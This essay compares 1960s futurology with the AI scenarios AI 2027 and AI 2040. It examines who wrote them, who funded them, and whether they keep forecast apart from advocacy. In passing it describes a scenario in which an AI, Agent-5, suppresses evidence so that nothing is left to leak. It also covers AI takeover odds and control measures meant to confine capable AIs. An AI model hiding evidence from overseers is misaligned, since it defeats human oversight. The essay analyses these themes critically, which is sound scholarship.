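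Secrecy does more than speed to keep people passive. The public hears about Agent-4 because one person leaks a memo. After the race vote, Agent-5 keeps any further evidence from appearing, so there is nothing left to leak. If an AI could do that, adding unions, judges and school boards to the scenario after about December 2027 would not save anyone in the race ending. Adding them earlier could change who gets to vote at the fork, so the scenario partly repeats the fault by the standard set out at the start.

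Speed is no defence for *AI 2040*, because its plan is meant to give people ten more years. *AI 2040* puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent. An American president would have to choose it in 2028 or 2029, and there is a presidential election in November 2028.

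## Checking who wrote the scenario and who paid

The AI scenarios contain little about how a town can block a data centre, what Taiwan's government could never sign, or how quickly a judge can issue an order. Planning officials, Taiwanese diplomats and trial lawyers know these things, so it is natural to ask whether people like them helped write the scenarios.

A reader can list the authors, the experts they consulted, the people who took part in their exercises and the funders, then look for kinds of knowledge that nobody on the list had. A missing profession counts against a scenario only if its members know something that would change the story. Each person's role also matters, because a reviewer can object to a passage but only an author can change it.

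### Heilbroner's count

Robert Heilbroner made a similar count in 1968, when he reviewed the Commission on the Year 2000's volume for The New York Review of Books. He found that three-quarters of the forty-odd contributors were social or natural scientists and only two were historians. There were no artists, writers, politicians, soldiers, architects, engineers, businessmen or students, and he said that the clergymen who used to foretell the future were gone too.

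Heilbroner was a little careless. Krister Stendahl, who wrote the volume's paper on religion, was a Lutheran priest, and John R. Pierce, who wrote on communication, was an electrical engineer at Bell Labs. "No politicians" was true but misleading, because Andersson's list of members includes Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor until 1965, and Eugene Rostow, who joined the State Department as an under secretary in 1966. Heilbroner also counted only professions and did not mention that Margaret Mead was the only woman with a paper in the volume.

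He argued more broadly that these scientists were "rather Establishmentarian". He repeated contributor Fred Iklé's observation that the Commission's agenda looked disconcertingly like President Johnson's Great Society programme.

Heilbroner wrote that if the Commission wanted to imagine a better world, it needed people from outside the establishment as much as it needed professors. He thought it should instead stick to projecting trends, which scientists could do by themselves. But Kahn and Wiener's neglect of working women and Pool's forecast of victory in Vietnam were both faults of projection that people with other experience could have corrected.

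### Who paid for the future

Robert Jungk and Johan Galtung were more concerned about money. In *Mankind 2000* (1969) they claimed that government departments, the military and large companies had ordered and financed at least four-fifths of all work on the future. Andersson quotes the figure but gives no tally to support it, so it is best treated as an informed estimate. Jungk and Galtung feared that powerful groups would end up with a monopoly on well-informed views of the future. Radical futurists called such commissioned work "establishment futurology", a label that echoed Soviet talk of "bourgeois science".

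The critics also had sponsors. Ossip Flechtheim's *Futurologie* grew out of a political science handbook that the Rockefeller Foundation had paid him to write. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania sponsored the 1972 Bucharest congress where the critics founded their federation, and it kept the delegates under surveillance.

The Ford Foundation's dealings with Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political scientist, show more clearly how funders exert influence. A Ford officer suggested that he set up a think tank, and the foundation began paying for it in the early 1960s. Ford wanted a liberal alternative to the Marxist planning that was spreading in poor countries. De Jouvenel soon lost interest in the prospects for democracy in Africa and Asia and wrote a book on the theory of conjecture instead. Foundation officials complained that he had strayed, and they did not renew the grant when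 it ran out in 1967.

### Hudson's staff and clients

Hudson fits Jungk and Galtung's description well. Kahn, a physicist, founded it with two lawyers, Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. Hudson began as a defence institute and still had contracts for research on Vietnam in the late 1960s, according to *Know-It-All*, Commentary's review of Bruce-Briggs's biography of Kahn. Kahn was deeply involved in "Vietnamization", the Pentagon's attempt to build up South Vietnam's forces while the Americans prepared to leave. Buchan (1972), in *Thinking about the future*, described an institute that by then depended largely on big business, which he thought was unusually eager to know what the future held.

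*The Year 2000* is credited to both Kahn and Wiener, but the reviewer in Commentary writes that the analysis was Kahn's and the writing was Wiener's. The reviewer adds that much of what Kahn "wrote" elsewhere was edited transcripts of his talks.

Hudson did know some of the kinds of people Heilbroner found missing. Its early members and consultants included the novelist Ralph Ellison and the French philosopher Raymond Aron, and the artist James Lee Byars spent time there in 1969. None of them visibly influenced the multifold trend, and including such people does little good if two others write the projections.

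It is harder to show that the clients' money distorted the work. In his review of *Things to Come* (1972), which Kahn wrote with Bruce-Briggs, Buchan noticed that the book had curiously little on access to energy and raw materials, although much of Kahn's constituency was already preoccupied with them. A year later Arab oil producers cut exports and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Kahn had neglected a subject that worried his paying customers, so a wish to please them cannot explain the gap. The Vietnam book also counts against a simple explanation based on money, since Hudson published arguments on both sides while working for the Pentagon.

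Funding may still have influenced which subjects Hudson studied. People there wrote mostly about what clients commissioned, and the Pentagon and large manufacturers had no reason to commission a study of working women or the civil rights movement.

### Kahn's counter-charge

Kahn thought his critics came from a narrow class too. He had already attributed the alarm about overpopulation to the self-interest of well-off people. Other American writers of the 1970s were developing a theory of a "new class" of professors, journalists and officials who earned their living with words and ideas and distrusted business. Bruce-Briggs edited a collection on the theory, *The New Class?* (1979).

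Kahn's own contribution was the idea of "educated incapacity", which he set out most fully in his book *World Economic Development* (1979). He defined it as an acquired inability to understand or even perceive a problem, let alone a solution, and credited the economist Thorstein Veblen with the original phrase, "trained incapacity". Kahn argued that the more expert people are, the less likely they are to see a solution outside the framework they learned. He gave the example that anyone who is ill should prefer a doctor to an amateur, but doctors are often the last to accept a new cure that contradicts accepted ideas.

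The passage is about experts in general, and the book appeared eleven years after Heilbroner's review and ten years after *Mankind 2000*, so it is not a direct reply to either. It still has some force as a criticism of Kahn's opponents. Andersson writes that their federation saw the world "primarily through the eyes of European and American intellectuals", and most of the early critics overlooked the women's movement, as Kahn did.

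The idea that training hides solutions fails as a defence of Hudson, because the remedy would be to ask people with different training, which is close to what Heilbroner recommended. The idea also applies to Kahn, who learned his trade by studying how two superpowers might fight a nuclear war and then expected Japan to behave like a third superpower.

### The circle around *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has five authors, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes their careers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy graduate student, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland built AI research tools and ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous, and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo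 Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Those four wrote the content and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, rewrote it, a division of labour much like Kahn and Wiener's.

The team does better than the Commission on two items of Heilbroner's list, because it had a writer and a student. But it had no historian, economist, soldier or politician, and no specialist on China, although China is one of the two main countries in the story.

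Kokotajlo's record is good evidence for Kahn's view of experts, because he predicted AI developments better than most people in the industry while working outside it. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before OpenAI hired him and more than a year before ChatGPT. It anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and broad American controls on chip exports to China. Its errors, according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, include dating the chip controls to mid-2024 rather than late 2022 and predicting a wave of AI-generated propaganda that did not arrive.

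The authors also consulted widely, by some measures. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including what *AI 2027* describes as "dozens of experts in each of AI governance and AI technical work". (The project's other page lists over 30 runs of the exercise and hundreds of reviewers.) Seventy-nine reviewers agreed to be named, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; the economist Anton Korinek; and the philosopher William MacAskill.

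The list includes some of the scenario's critics. Gary Marcus reviewed a draft before he attacked the published version, and so did Daan Juijn, who went on to warn about Europe's position. The authors clearly did not avoid disagreement. But Marcus disagrees with them about how fast AI will improve, a dispute among people who study AI. The best-known reviewers work on machine learning, AI safety or AI policy, or on philosophy and economics with a strong interest in AI. None of them is a trade unionist, a judge or a historian of China. Other kinds of people may have commented privately, particularly government staff, who often have reasons to keep their names off such lists.

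The exercises brought in more people, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Each one lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project chose that date because it was the last point in the story that felt anything like a robust prediction.

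The game's starting point limits what players can contribute. A player who thinks workers would have organised in 2026, or that the Dutch would have held up the supply of chip-making machines, cannot act on that view because the game starts later. Inviting a union organiser would therefore change less than one might hope.

Forecasters at RAND had a similar problem in the 1960s with the Delphi method. They asked a panel of experts when certain events would happen and how likely they were, showed everyone the majority view, and asked again until the answers converged. In the 1964 study, a quarter of the experts rated nuclear war as highly probable. Andersson recounts critics' complaint that the method assessed how probable such a war was but not whether it was desirable, a problem that a larger panel would not have fixed.

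The *AI 2027* team invited criticism far more actively than Hudson did. They published their footnotes and research alongside the story and offered $100 for each error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. The prizes are an improvement, though they mostly attract people who already follow the subject. *AI and Leviathan*, one of three existing scenarios that the project said would have met its standard, was by Samuel Hammond, who was already a named reviewer.

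### *AI 2040* and its donors

*AI 2040* has six authors, four of whom also wrote *AI 2027*. The other two are Brendan Halstead, a mathematics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on "control", which means getting useful work out of an AI that might be hostile. Greenblatt had reviewed *AI 2027*. Alexander wrote less this time and chose not to be listed as an author, partly to discuss the plan more freely.

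The plan is most detailed on the subjects its authors know best. Dean specialises in chips, and the plan accounts for 98.5 per cent of them. Greenblatt works on control, which, as Astral Codex Ten explains, is supposed to keep everyone safe in the mid-2030s, when guards, monitors and locked-down data centres confine AIs as capable as the best human minds.

The scenario's main page lists the categories of people the AI Futures Project consulted, which are more varied than for *AI 2027*, at least on the government side. Staff at Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the *AI 2027* website and runs the online forum LessWrong, also worked on the plan for months. One of them praised it in a public discussion of the launch, calling it the best plan they had seen written up in such detail, though not the best they had seen overall.

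The AI Futures Project is a charity and says that most of its funding comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. This is more than it disclosed in an earlier statement, which mentioned only donations and grants. It lists no governments, armed forces or large companies among its funders, so it belongs to the independent fifth by Jungk and Galtung's test.

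However, the project has ties to the AI industry through its donors and staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Jonas Vollmer, who ran the project's operations when *AI 2027* came out, also helps manage a fund that invested early in Anthropic, as Alexander disclosed at the time in Astral Codex Ten.

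These investments seem unlikely to have influenced the plan, because *AI 2040* recommends that AI companies publish their research and let dozens of competitors catch up, which would be bad for anyone holding shares in a leading company. The donors' convictions are a more likely influence. Tallinn has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he supports people who take that possibility seriously. Someone who expected AI to be an ordinary technology would probably not have funded either scenario. As with Ford and de Jouvenel, a funder can shape a field by choosing which work to keep funding, without asking for changes to the text.

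| | *The Year 2000* | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two, from one institute | Five, including a blogger and a student | Six, four of them from *AI 2027* |
| Others who had a say | Hudson colleagues and the Commission | More than 100 reviewers and about 25 exercises, mostly with AI specialists | AI company experts, policymakers and security specialists |
| Who funded the organisation | Defence agencies, then increasingly large companies | Donations and grants | A charitable fund, one major donor and smaller gifts |
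| Useful knowledge in short supply | Women's work, social movements, Vietnam | Labour, courts, other countries | Chinese and Taiwanese politics, local government |

### Essays by the people building AI

The heads of AI companies also write about the future, and unlike the AI Futures Project, they have a financial interest in it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and prophetic in tone, while Amodei's is about ten times longer and reads more like a scientific review, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both.

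- **Self-exemption.** The writer disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to foresee the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- **Inevitability.** The writer presents decisions by particular companies as the next stage of history. Altman runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, as though nobody had chosen to build it.
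- **Absorbed risk.** The writer concedes a danger and moves on without letting it alter the forecast. Altman gives the risks about a sentence before saying that the upside is tremendous.
- **Indispensability.** The writer describes a future that people can reach only through companies like the writer's own, and leaves out investors, revenue and competitors.

Barkett calls such a vision a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the study of science and society for a shared picture of a desirable future that depends on technology. Governments used to produce most of them, as when Washington promoted civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, and voters could at least hold those governments to account, whereas nobody elects Altman or Amodei. Barkett also points out that poor people in developing countries appear in the essays mainly as beneficiaries, with no part in deciding what AI should be for.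 Jungk and Galtung made a similar complaint in 1969.

Barkett argues that the two men's position produces the resemblance, since they run rival companies, have different temperaments, and ought to want to sound different. This causal claim is weaker than Barkett's description of the essays. Two essays are a very small sample, and both belong to a genre in which a chief executive tells the public why the company's product matters. Barkett concedes that imitation or a shared interest in attracting investment may explain part of the resemblance, and that there is no comparable company that failed to produce such an essay. The claim about the first move is also hard to refute, because Amodei's caution counts as evidence for the theory and its absence would too. Barkett proposes testing whether the caution narrows the claims that follow, and judges that Amodei's does not. But Amodei discusses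 five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and human institutions, and a reader could fairly say that those restrain his forecast.

*AI 2027* is a useful comparison because most of its technical expectations are similar and its authors do not run a company. It partly makes Barkett's second move, since it treats the companies' success as the default. The third and fourth moves are missing. Danger drives the plot, and people need protecting from the company at the centre of the story.

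Kokotajlo's career offers a second comparison, between the same writer during and after his employment at OpenAI. *What 2026 Looks Like* promised a sequel about 2027 and later. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI limited what he could say in public while he worked there, and the sequel did not appear. He left in 2024, refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company even though this put most of his family's wealth at risk, and *AI 2027* came out the next year. An employer can evidently keep a scenario from being published. It is less clear whether an employer changes what people believe, because those who disagree most strongly with a company tend to leave.

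### Authors or questions

The omissions in the AI scenarios could follow from who the authors are or from the questions they chose. *AI 2027* asks what will probably happen if companies race, while *AI 2040* asks what would happen if governments adopted a particular plan. An author who knew Dutch export policy well might still leave it out of a story in which everything important happens within eight months.

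The two scenarios allow a partial test, because mostly the same people wrote both. Some of the gaps changed when the question did. Other countries do almost nothing in *AI 2027* but get data centres and a share of the wealth in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* also has a new gap, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the launch post. The reader complained that it never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, although the government has the legal tools and the companies are unpopular. Ignorance does not explain the omission, because in *AI 2027* officials draw the companies into something like the Pentagon's relationship with defence contractors, and stop short of nationalising them.

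Some omissions reflect the readers the authors had in mind, rather than what the authors knew or the question they asked. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved its plans for dividing up the galaxies out of the main text of *AI 2040* for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. When a reader asked why the alternative plans did not include genetic or technological enhancement of human intelligence, one of the authors replied in the same online discussion that it mattered less than people thought and that the topic would "raise a lot of hackles".

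The scenario format also forces some choices. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it often wrote up ideas it liked, then found that they contradicted something else in the story and had to drop one or the other.

The plan's treatment of China's domestic politics is the best evidence that authorship matters. Friedman objects that it shows Chinese leaders as frightened of losing a race, when the Communist Party also values AI as a way of managing society and strengthening the state. He adds that power could become even more concentrated inside China under the deal. The authors allowed only America to be unrealistically wise, so China's politics was part of their question. They worked hard on whether China would sign but left out much of what a specialist on the Party would have put first, most likely because none of them is such a specialist.

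New authors can bring a different continent into a scenario and still take their view of the technology from the same few sources. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank whose team includes people with experience of EU foresight work, built its own AI scenarios. Its main technical sources were Epoch AI on computing power, Stanford's AI Index, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, and the International AI Safety Report. American forecasters rely on much the same material.

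By the standard set out at the start, the scenarios partly repeat the fault of narrow authorship. In *AI 2040*, it affects the judgment of whether Beijing would keep the agreement, and the whole plan depends on that. In *AI 2027*, the missing knowledge matters less as the story approaches the October vote. Jungk and Galtung's charge about money does not apply to the scenarios in its original form.

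Better evidence already exists for the AI scenarios in the reviewers' comments on the drafts. If nobody mentioned unions or Taiwanese consent, the circle of reviewers was too narrow. If several people did and the authors decided it would not alter the ending, the omission came from the question the authors set out to answer. The project could publish the comments, removing the names of reviewers who prefer anonymity. Historians might make the same check on the Commission on the Year 2000, whose volume includes near-verbatim reports of its working sessions. They would have trouble going beyond that volume, since Andersson found in 2012 that Daniel Bell's records at the American Academy were closed indefinitely.

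Repeating the tabletop exercise as an experiment could settle more, and it is cheap to run. The organisers could run ten games starting in early 2026 and ten starting in April 2027. For each date, the usual AI specialists would play five games, and union officials, judges, Taiwanese and Dutch diplomats and scholars of Chinese politics would play the other five. Before play began, the organisers would write down which institutions to look out for. If courts and unions matter only when the second group plays, whatever the date, the omissions come from the authors. If they also matter to the AI specialists when the game starts earlier, the omissions come from the question. Five games of each kind would reveal only large differences. All twenty would need between 160 and 280 players, probably no more than have already taken part.

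## Checking whether forecast and advocacy are separate

The AI Futures Project said in its announcement of *AI 2040* that it had now "tried out both forecasting and planning". Largely the same people predicted AI's effects on the world in 2025 and recommended government responses in 2026. Kahn and his colleagues also did both, and critics in the 1960s disagreed about whether that was a fault.

Combining forecast and advocacy can go wrong in two ways. First, wanting a particular result can bias the forecast, as when an engineer campaigning for a higher sea wall has a reason to prefer the higher estimate of the next flood. Second, even an unbiased forecast can change events because people act on it, and the more powerful those people are, the more they can change. A rumour of a petrol shortage can cause one by sending drivers out to fill their tanks. A warning of a traffic jam can prevent the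 jam if enough drivers take another road.

### Heilbroner's astronomer

In The New York Review of Books, Heilbroner wrote that his deepest disappointment with the Commission on the Year 2000 was that its members took two positions at once. Sometimes they stood "above" the system and reported its trends, as an astronomer plots the movement of the planets. At other times they stood "within" it and tried to change its course. He thought both activities were useful, but that mixing them had made the Commission "at once the predicter and the maker of the future".

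People accept an unwelcome forecast, he argued, because they hope to prove it wrong by acting on it. They will act only if they trust the forecast, and they can trust it only if the forecasters are not responsible for what anyone does as a result. Forecasters who also have a policy to promote find it very hard to stay objective.

Heilbroner took his warning from a story Bell had told the Commission to show how wrong forecasters could be. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors exhibited Futurama, a huge model of the city of 1960, with towers a quarter of a mile high and seven-lane highways where drivers could choose to go 100 or 200 miles an hour. Heilbroner feared that the Commission would repeat General Motors' mistakes in a more sophisticated form.

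General Motors sold cars, so its picture of 1960 was also an advertisement. The towers it showed did not appear, but many of the highways did, after Congress agreed in 1956 to pay for a national network that the car industry had wanted for years. The company was most accurate about the highways, which it was campaigning for. Some advocates get the future right because they help to build it, although Heilbroner worried that advocates would get it wrong.

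The comparison with astronomy is also shaky, because forecasts do not affect how planets move. Heilbroner's own argument depends on people reading forecasts and changing course, so a forecaster with an audience is part of the system being forecast anyway. The division of labour he wanted is still possible, as when meteorologists predict hurricanes and leave it to governors to order evacuations.

Kahn and Wiener came fairly close to separating forecast from advocacy in their *Daedalus* chapter, which supplied baselines for other people's arguments. Elsewhere Hudson mixed the two. It forecast that Brazil would stay poor and also proposed damming the Amazon. Kahn helped the Pentagon with Vietnamization around the time he was arguing in print that a better strategy could still bring success in Vietnam.

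### Forecasting a clash

Robert Jungk was more worried about forecasts that change events. In May 1965 he reported for the West German newspaper *Die Zeit* on a conference of American and European forecasters. (Andersson places the conference at Yale, though the article's headline puts it in Paris.) He thought the Americans were cowboys or, worse, social engineers trying to manipulate events to fit their new science, and that they were dangerously close to producing the world clash they were predicting.

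A recent episode gave him some support. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four. The United States then deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union responded with its own build-up. The forecast had thus helped to produce a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles by about 1970.

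The forecast of a missile gap was not the only cause of the American buildup, because Kennedy's government knew by the autumn of 1961 that the gap did not exist and kept building missiles.

Frightening forecasts can also have the opposite effect. Andersson credits the predictions of the 1960s with prompting the peace and environmental movements to try to prevent what was forecast. The effect of a forecast therefore depends partly on whether its reader is, for example, a general who can order missiles or a citizen who can join a march.

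### Choosing a future

Bertrand de Jouvenel thought that studying the future always meant choosing between several possible developments. He named his project Futuribles, from the French for "possible futures", and called conjecture an art, not a science. He wanted forecasters to reflect on their own part in their conjectures, and he criticised game theory for narrowing the future to a few predictable outcomes. Ossip Flechtheim went further, arguing that the future was the hope for a better world and that forecasters should not try to foretell it.

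Some of the forecasters they opposed had similar ambitions. Olaf Helmer, who helped develop the Delphi method at RAND, described prediction as a social technology for choosing the best possible future. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, the Soviet forecaster, wanted to know how to get people to "act decisively in order to create their desired future". By then nearly everyone in the field admitted to wanting to shape the future, and they disagreed mainly about who should do it.

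Heilbroner and de Jouvenel seem to contradict each other, but a writer can give both much of what they wanted by marking which parts of a text are predictions and which are wishes. Readers can then allow for the writer's hopes when judging the predictions. The AI scenario writers have tried to mark this distinction.

### What the AI scenario writers set out to do

The *AI 2027* team meant it as a forecast, not a recommendation, but they also hoped to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". These aims are compatible. Heilbroner also wanted people to act on forecasts, as long as the wish for action did not affect the numbers.

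Someone who wants people to be alarmed about AI has a reason to predict an early date, and the authors' errors in the first year were in that direction. But they graded their own predictions in public, and over the following winter they moved their dates later even though this weakened the case for urgency, which campaigners who had fixed the answer in advance would not have done.

The title of AI 2027 caused more trouble than its numbers. A note explaining that 2027 was the forecast's most likely year, not its median, was added only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Anyone who remembers only the title will think the forecast was more confident than it was.

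*AI 2040* is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project labels the plan a recommendation and its effects predictions, and the host of Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* noted the change from *AI 2027*, introducing *AI 2040* as a report "of a different sort with a different goal". However, the people who want governments to adopt Plan A are also predicting how well it would work, and Heilbroner distrusted this mixture of advocacy and forecasting.

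### The odds on Plan A

The supplement *Comparing Possible Plans* gives numbers for both what the authors want and what they expect. Eli Lifland estimated how well each option would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029, and five of the authors gave the odds that it would happen. Hamamoto (2026) summarises the results in *What Is AI 2040?*

| Plan | What the United States does | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
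|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with other countries | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and uses the time for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Buys time with domestic regulation and export controls | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

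The Plan B figures are for a version that includes physical attacks. Plan S, the full halt, is missing because Lifland did not score it.

The authors rate their recommended plan as one of the least likely and a race as the most likely. Campaigners don't usually say that their campaign will probably fail, so these odds are good evidence that the authors can tell their hopes from their expectations. The higher range of 5 to 20 per cent, from the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, covers Plan A "or something like it". The authors also don't promise that the treaty would last. One reader of the announcement thought they expected it to fall apart eventually, and one of their supplements is called *Deal Decline*.

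The table also shows why they recommend an unlikely plan. By Lifland's estimates, replacing a race with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points. A campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from a race to Plan A would therefore raise that chance by almost half a point. With humanity's survival at stake, that is a large gain, even from a campaign that will probably fail.

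This argument depends on the 47-point gap, which is a forecast by Lifland, who favours the plan. He is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, and confident only that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His estimates are also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, since Lifland's figure implies a 28 per cent chance of an AI takeover alone.

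*AI 2027* does not repeat the fault Heilbroner criticized. It keeps forecast and advocacy separate, and its authors corrected their numbers when they were wrong. *AI 2040* partly repeats the fault. It honestly labels which parts are forecast and which are advocacy, but nobody without a stake in the plan has made a comparable estimate of its effects.

### Who has read the scenarios

Vice President Vance, the most powerful known reader of *AI 2027*, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause.

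Vance already thought of AI as a race before *AI 2027* came out. In February 2025, two months earlier, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The interview shows that he read the scenario, but not that it changed his mind.

The writers have since addressed US policymakers directly. According to Hamamoto, they published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Congressional staff had already played the team's tabletop exercise. Hamamoto quotes a description of Larsen as lead author of a scenario "illustrating our recommendation to US policymakers".

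All this shows that the authors had access to people in government, who read their scenarios, listened to them and played their game. Nobody has yet documented a law, an executive order or an offer to China that resulted from this access. Hudson's influence is easier to trace because clients commissioned its work under contract.

A forecast can come true without having influenced events. Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post correctly predicted American chip export controls, but hardly anyone would claim that the officials who drafted them got the idea from it.

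### Whether a story about a race encourages one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, makes the general objection that talking about AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. They argue that such talk encourages governments and companies to cut corners on safety and makes it harder for rivals to discuss common problems. It can also start a real race, because each side has to prepare for the possibility that the other believes the talk.

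*AI 2027* contains much that a hawkish reader could use. An official who remembered the stolen model and the narrow American lead, but forgot the endings, could conclude that the United States should guard its models, spend more and never pause. Some Chinese commenters on Zhihu drew the equivalent lesson for Beijing.

The authors' best reply is that, in their plot, racing gets everyone in both countries killed. *AI 2040* also criticises the thinking behind the race. Its authors guess that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and go ahead anyway, perhaps because each thinks he is a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival company. The authors would rather advocate something good, and they write that "if enough people do likewise, it can happen", so they are hoping for a self-fulfilling forecast of their own.

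They also treat the two countries fairly evenly when describing sabotage. In Hamamoto's summary of Plan B, neither country is the villain, and both escalate because each fears the other will get there first.

The order of events also helps the authors. American controls on chip exports date from 2022. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes a White House order, signed in January 2025, that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". *AI 2027* came out that April, so it cannot have started the race, though it may have added to it. It is not yet known whether it did. Finding out would require knowing what particular officials in Washington and Beijing believed before they read the scenario and what they did differently afterwards.

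### Stories that leave out choices

Oldenburg and Papyshev worry about a subtler effect, in which a story about the future makes some policies seem like the only ones available. They compared three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen used to work, warns that superintelligence will probably kill everyone and calls for an international "off switch". In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrates faster technological development and treats regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does now, wants the communities AI affects to lead research and be free to refuse harmful systems.

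All three writers treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. For example, a 2023 American order applied extra rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, as if the danger grew with the computing power.

They acknowledge that they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers, so their evidence shows resemblance but not influence. Their sample of three texts is also small, and one would expect a manifesto to offer a single remedy. Their criticism does describe *AI 2027* rather well, though they do not discuss it, since the story leads to one vote in which ten people choose between two options.

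*AI 2040* compares several plans, and Larsen has asked for more, complaining that nobody had publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth, which makes it hard to see the trade-offs. That is close to what de Jouvenel wanted. But every plan assumes that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so a policymaker who thinks it will take forty will not find a plan there for that timeline.

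Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments watch how AI systems perform in use and adjust the rules as they learn. This is sensible for harms that people can notice and correct, such as a biased hiring program. *AI 2027* suggests the objection that nobody can adjust the rules after an AI takeover. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely an irreversible disaster is and how much warning people would get.

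### The political change that Plan A needs

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety movement's worldview, including its idea of a race with China. In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in that year's election. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end", and China accepts an offer to cooperate.

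The assumption is defensible, since *Plan A* recommends that change of mind and gives it a low chance of happening. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, adds that some unlikely things do happen, and that a scenario without any would be even less likely. But the assumption limits what the scenario can test. *Plan A* examines in great detail what happens after the two presidents agree. Friedman points out that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits on capability or who inspects sites connected to the military. A proposal for ending a race has to deal with those questions first.

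*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, separates reasons to think that trying for the plan would fail by its authors' own standards from reasons to think that it would destroy things the reviewer cares about. A forecast can be judged on accuracy alone, but a recommendation must also be judged on what happens if people try it and stop halfway.

The authors warn of this danger in Plan B, where a government could easily take up the sabotage and leave out the slowdown, combining the risks of a race with an early conflict. Plan A could also be adopted only in part. It begins with a register of AI chips, and by the end of the first year every company holding more than about $18 million worth has declared them or been found out. A president could set up that register without China's agreement and without requiring companies to publish their research. The government would then know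 where all the large computers were, but the public would know no more than before about what ran on them.

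## What wider authorship has changed

Most of Hudson's critics agreed that more kinds of people should write about the future. Since the 1960s, people have tried this in neighbourhood meetings, an international federation, a world model built in Argentina and, recently, scenarios about AI. The results changed most when newcomers chose the question, and least when they only commented on someone else's draft. Few of their texts have reached readers as powerful as those of *AI 2027*.

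### Workshops and sit-ins

Robert Jungk complained about who paid the forecasters, but he also invented the future workshop, a meeting where ordinary people work out what they want from the future and how to get it. Andersson (2018) explains in *The Future of the World* that a workshop had three phases.

1. **Criticism.** Participants say what is wrong now and what they fear most about the future.
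2. **Free invention.** They describe how they would most like things to be, without asking whether it is possible.
3. **Planning.** They work out what would have to change for that future to come about, and what stands in the way.

For example, residents of a district due for rebuilding might first complain that rents will rise, then imagine owning the buildings together, and finally find out who owns the land and which councillors to lobby.

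Jungk's workshops drew on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who taught poor adults to read by discussing their own circumstances with them. Participants in an early workshop, at a music festival in Klagenfurt, Austria, considered what music could do to change capitalist society. From 1968 Jungk ran workshops with students occupying the Free University in Berlin, and later with company employees, hospital patients and people whose neighbourhoods faced redevelopment. Andersson compares the method to a reversed Delphi procedure in which ordinary people are the experts.

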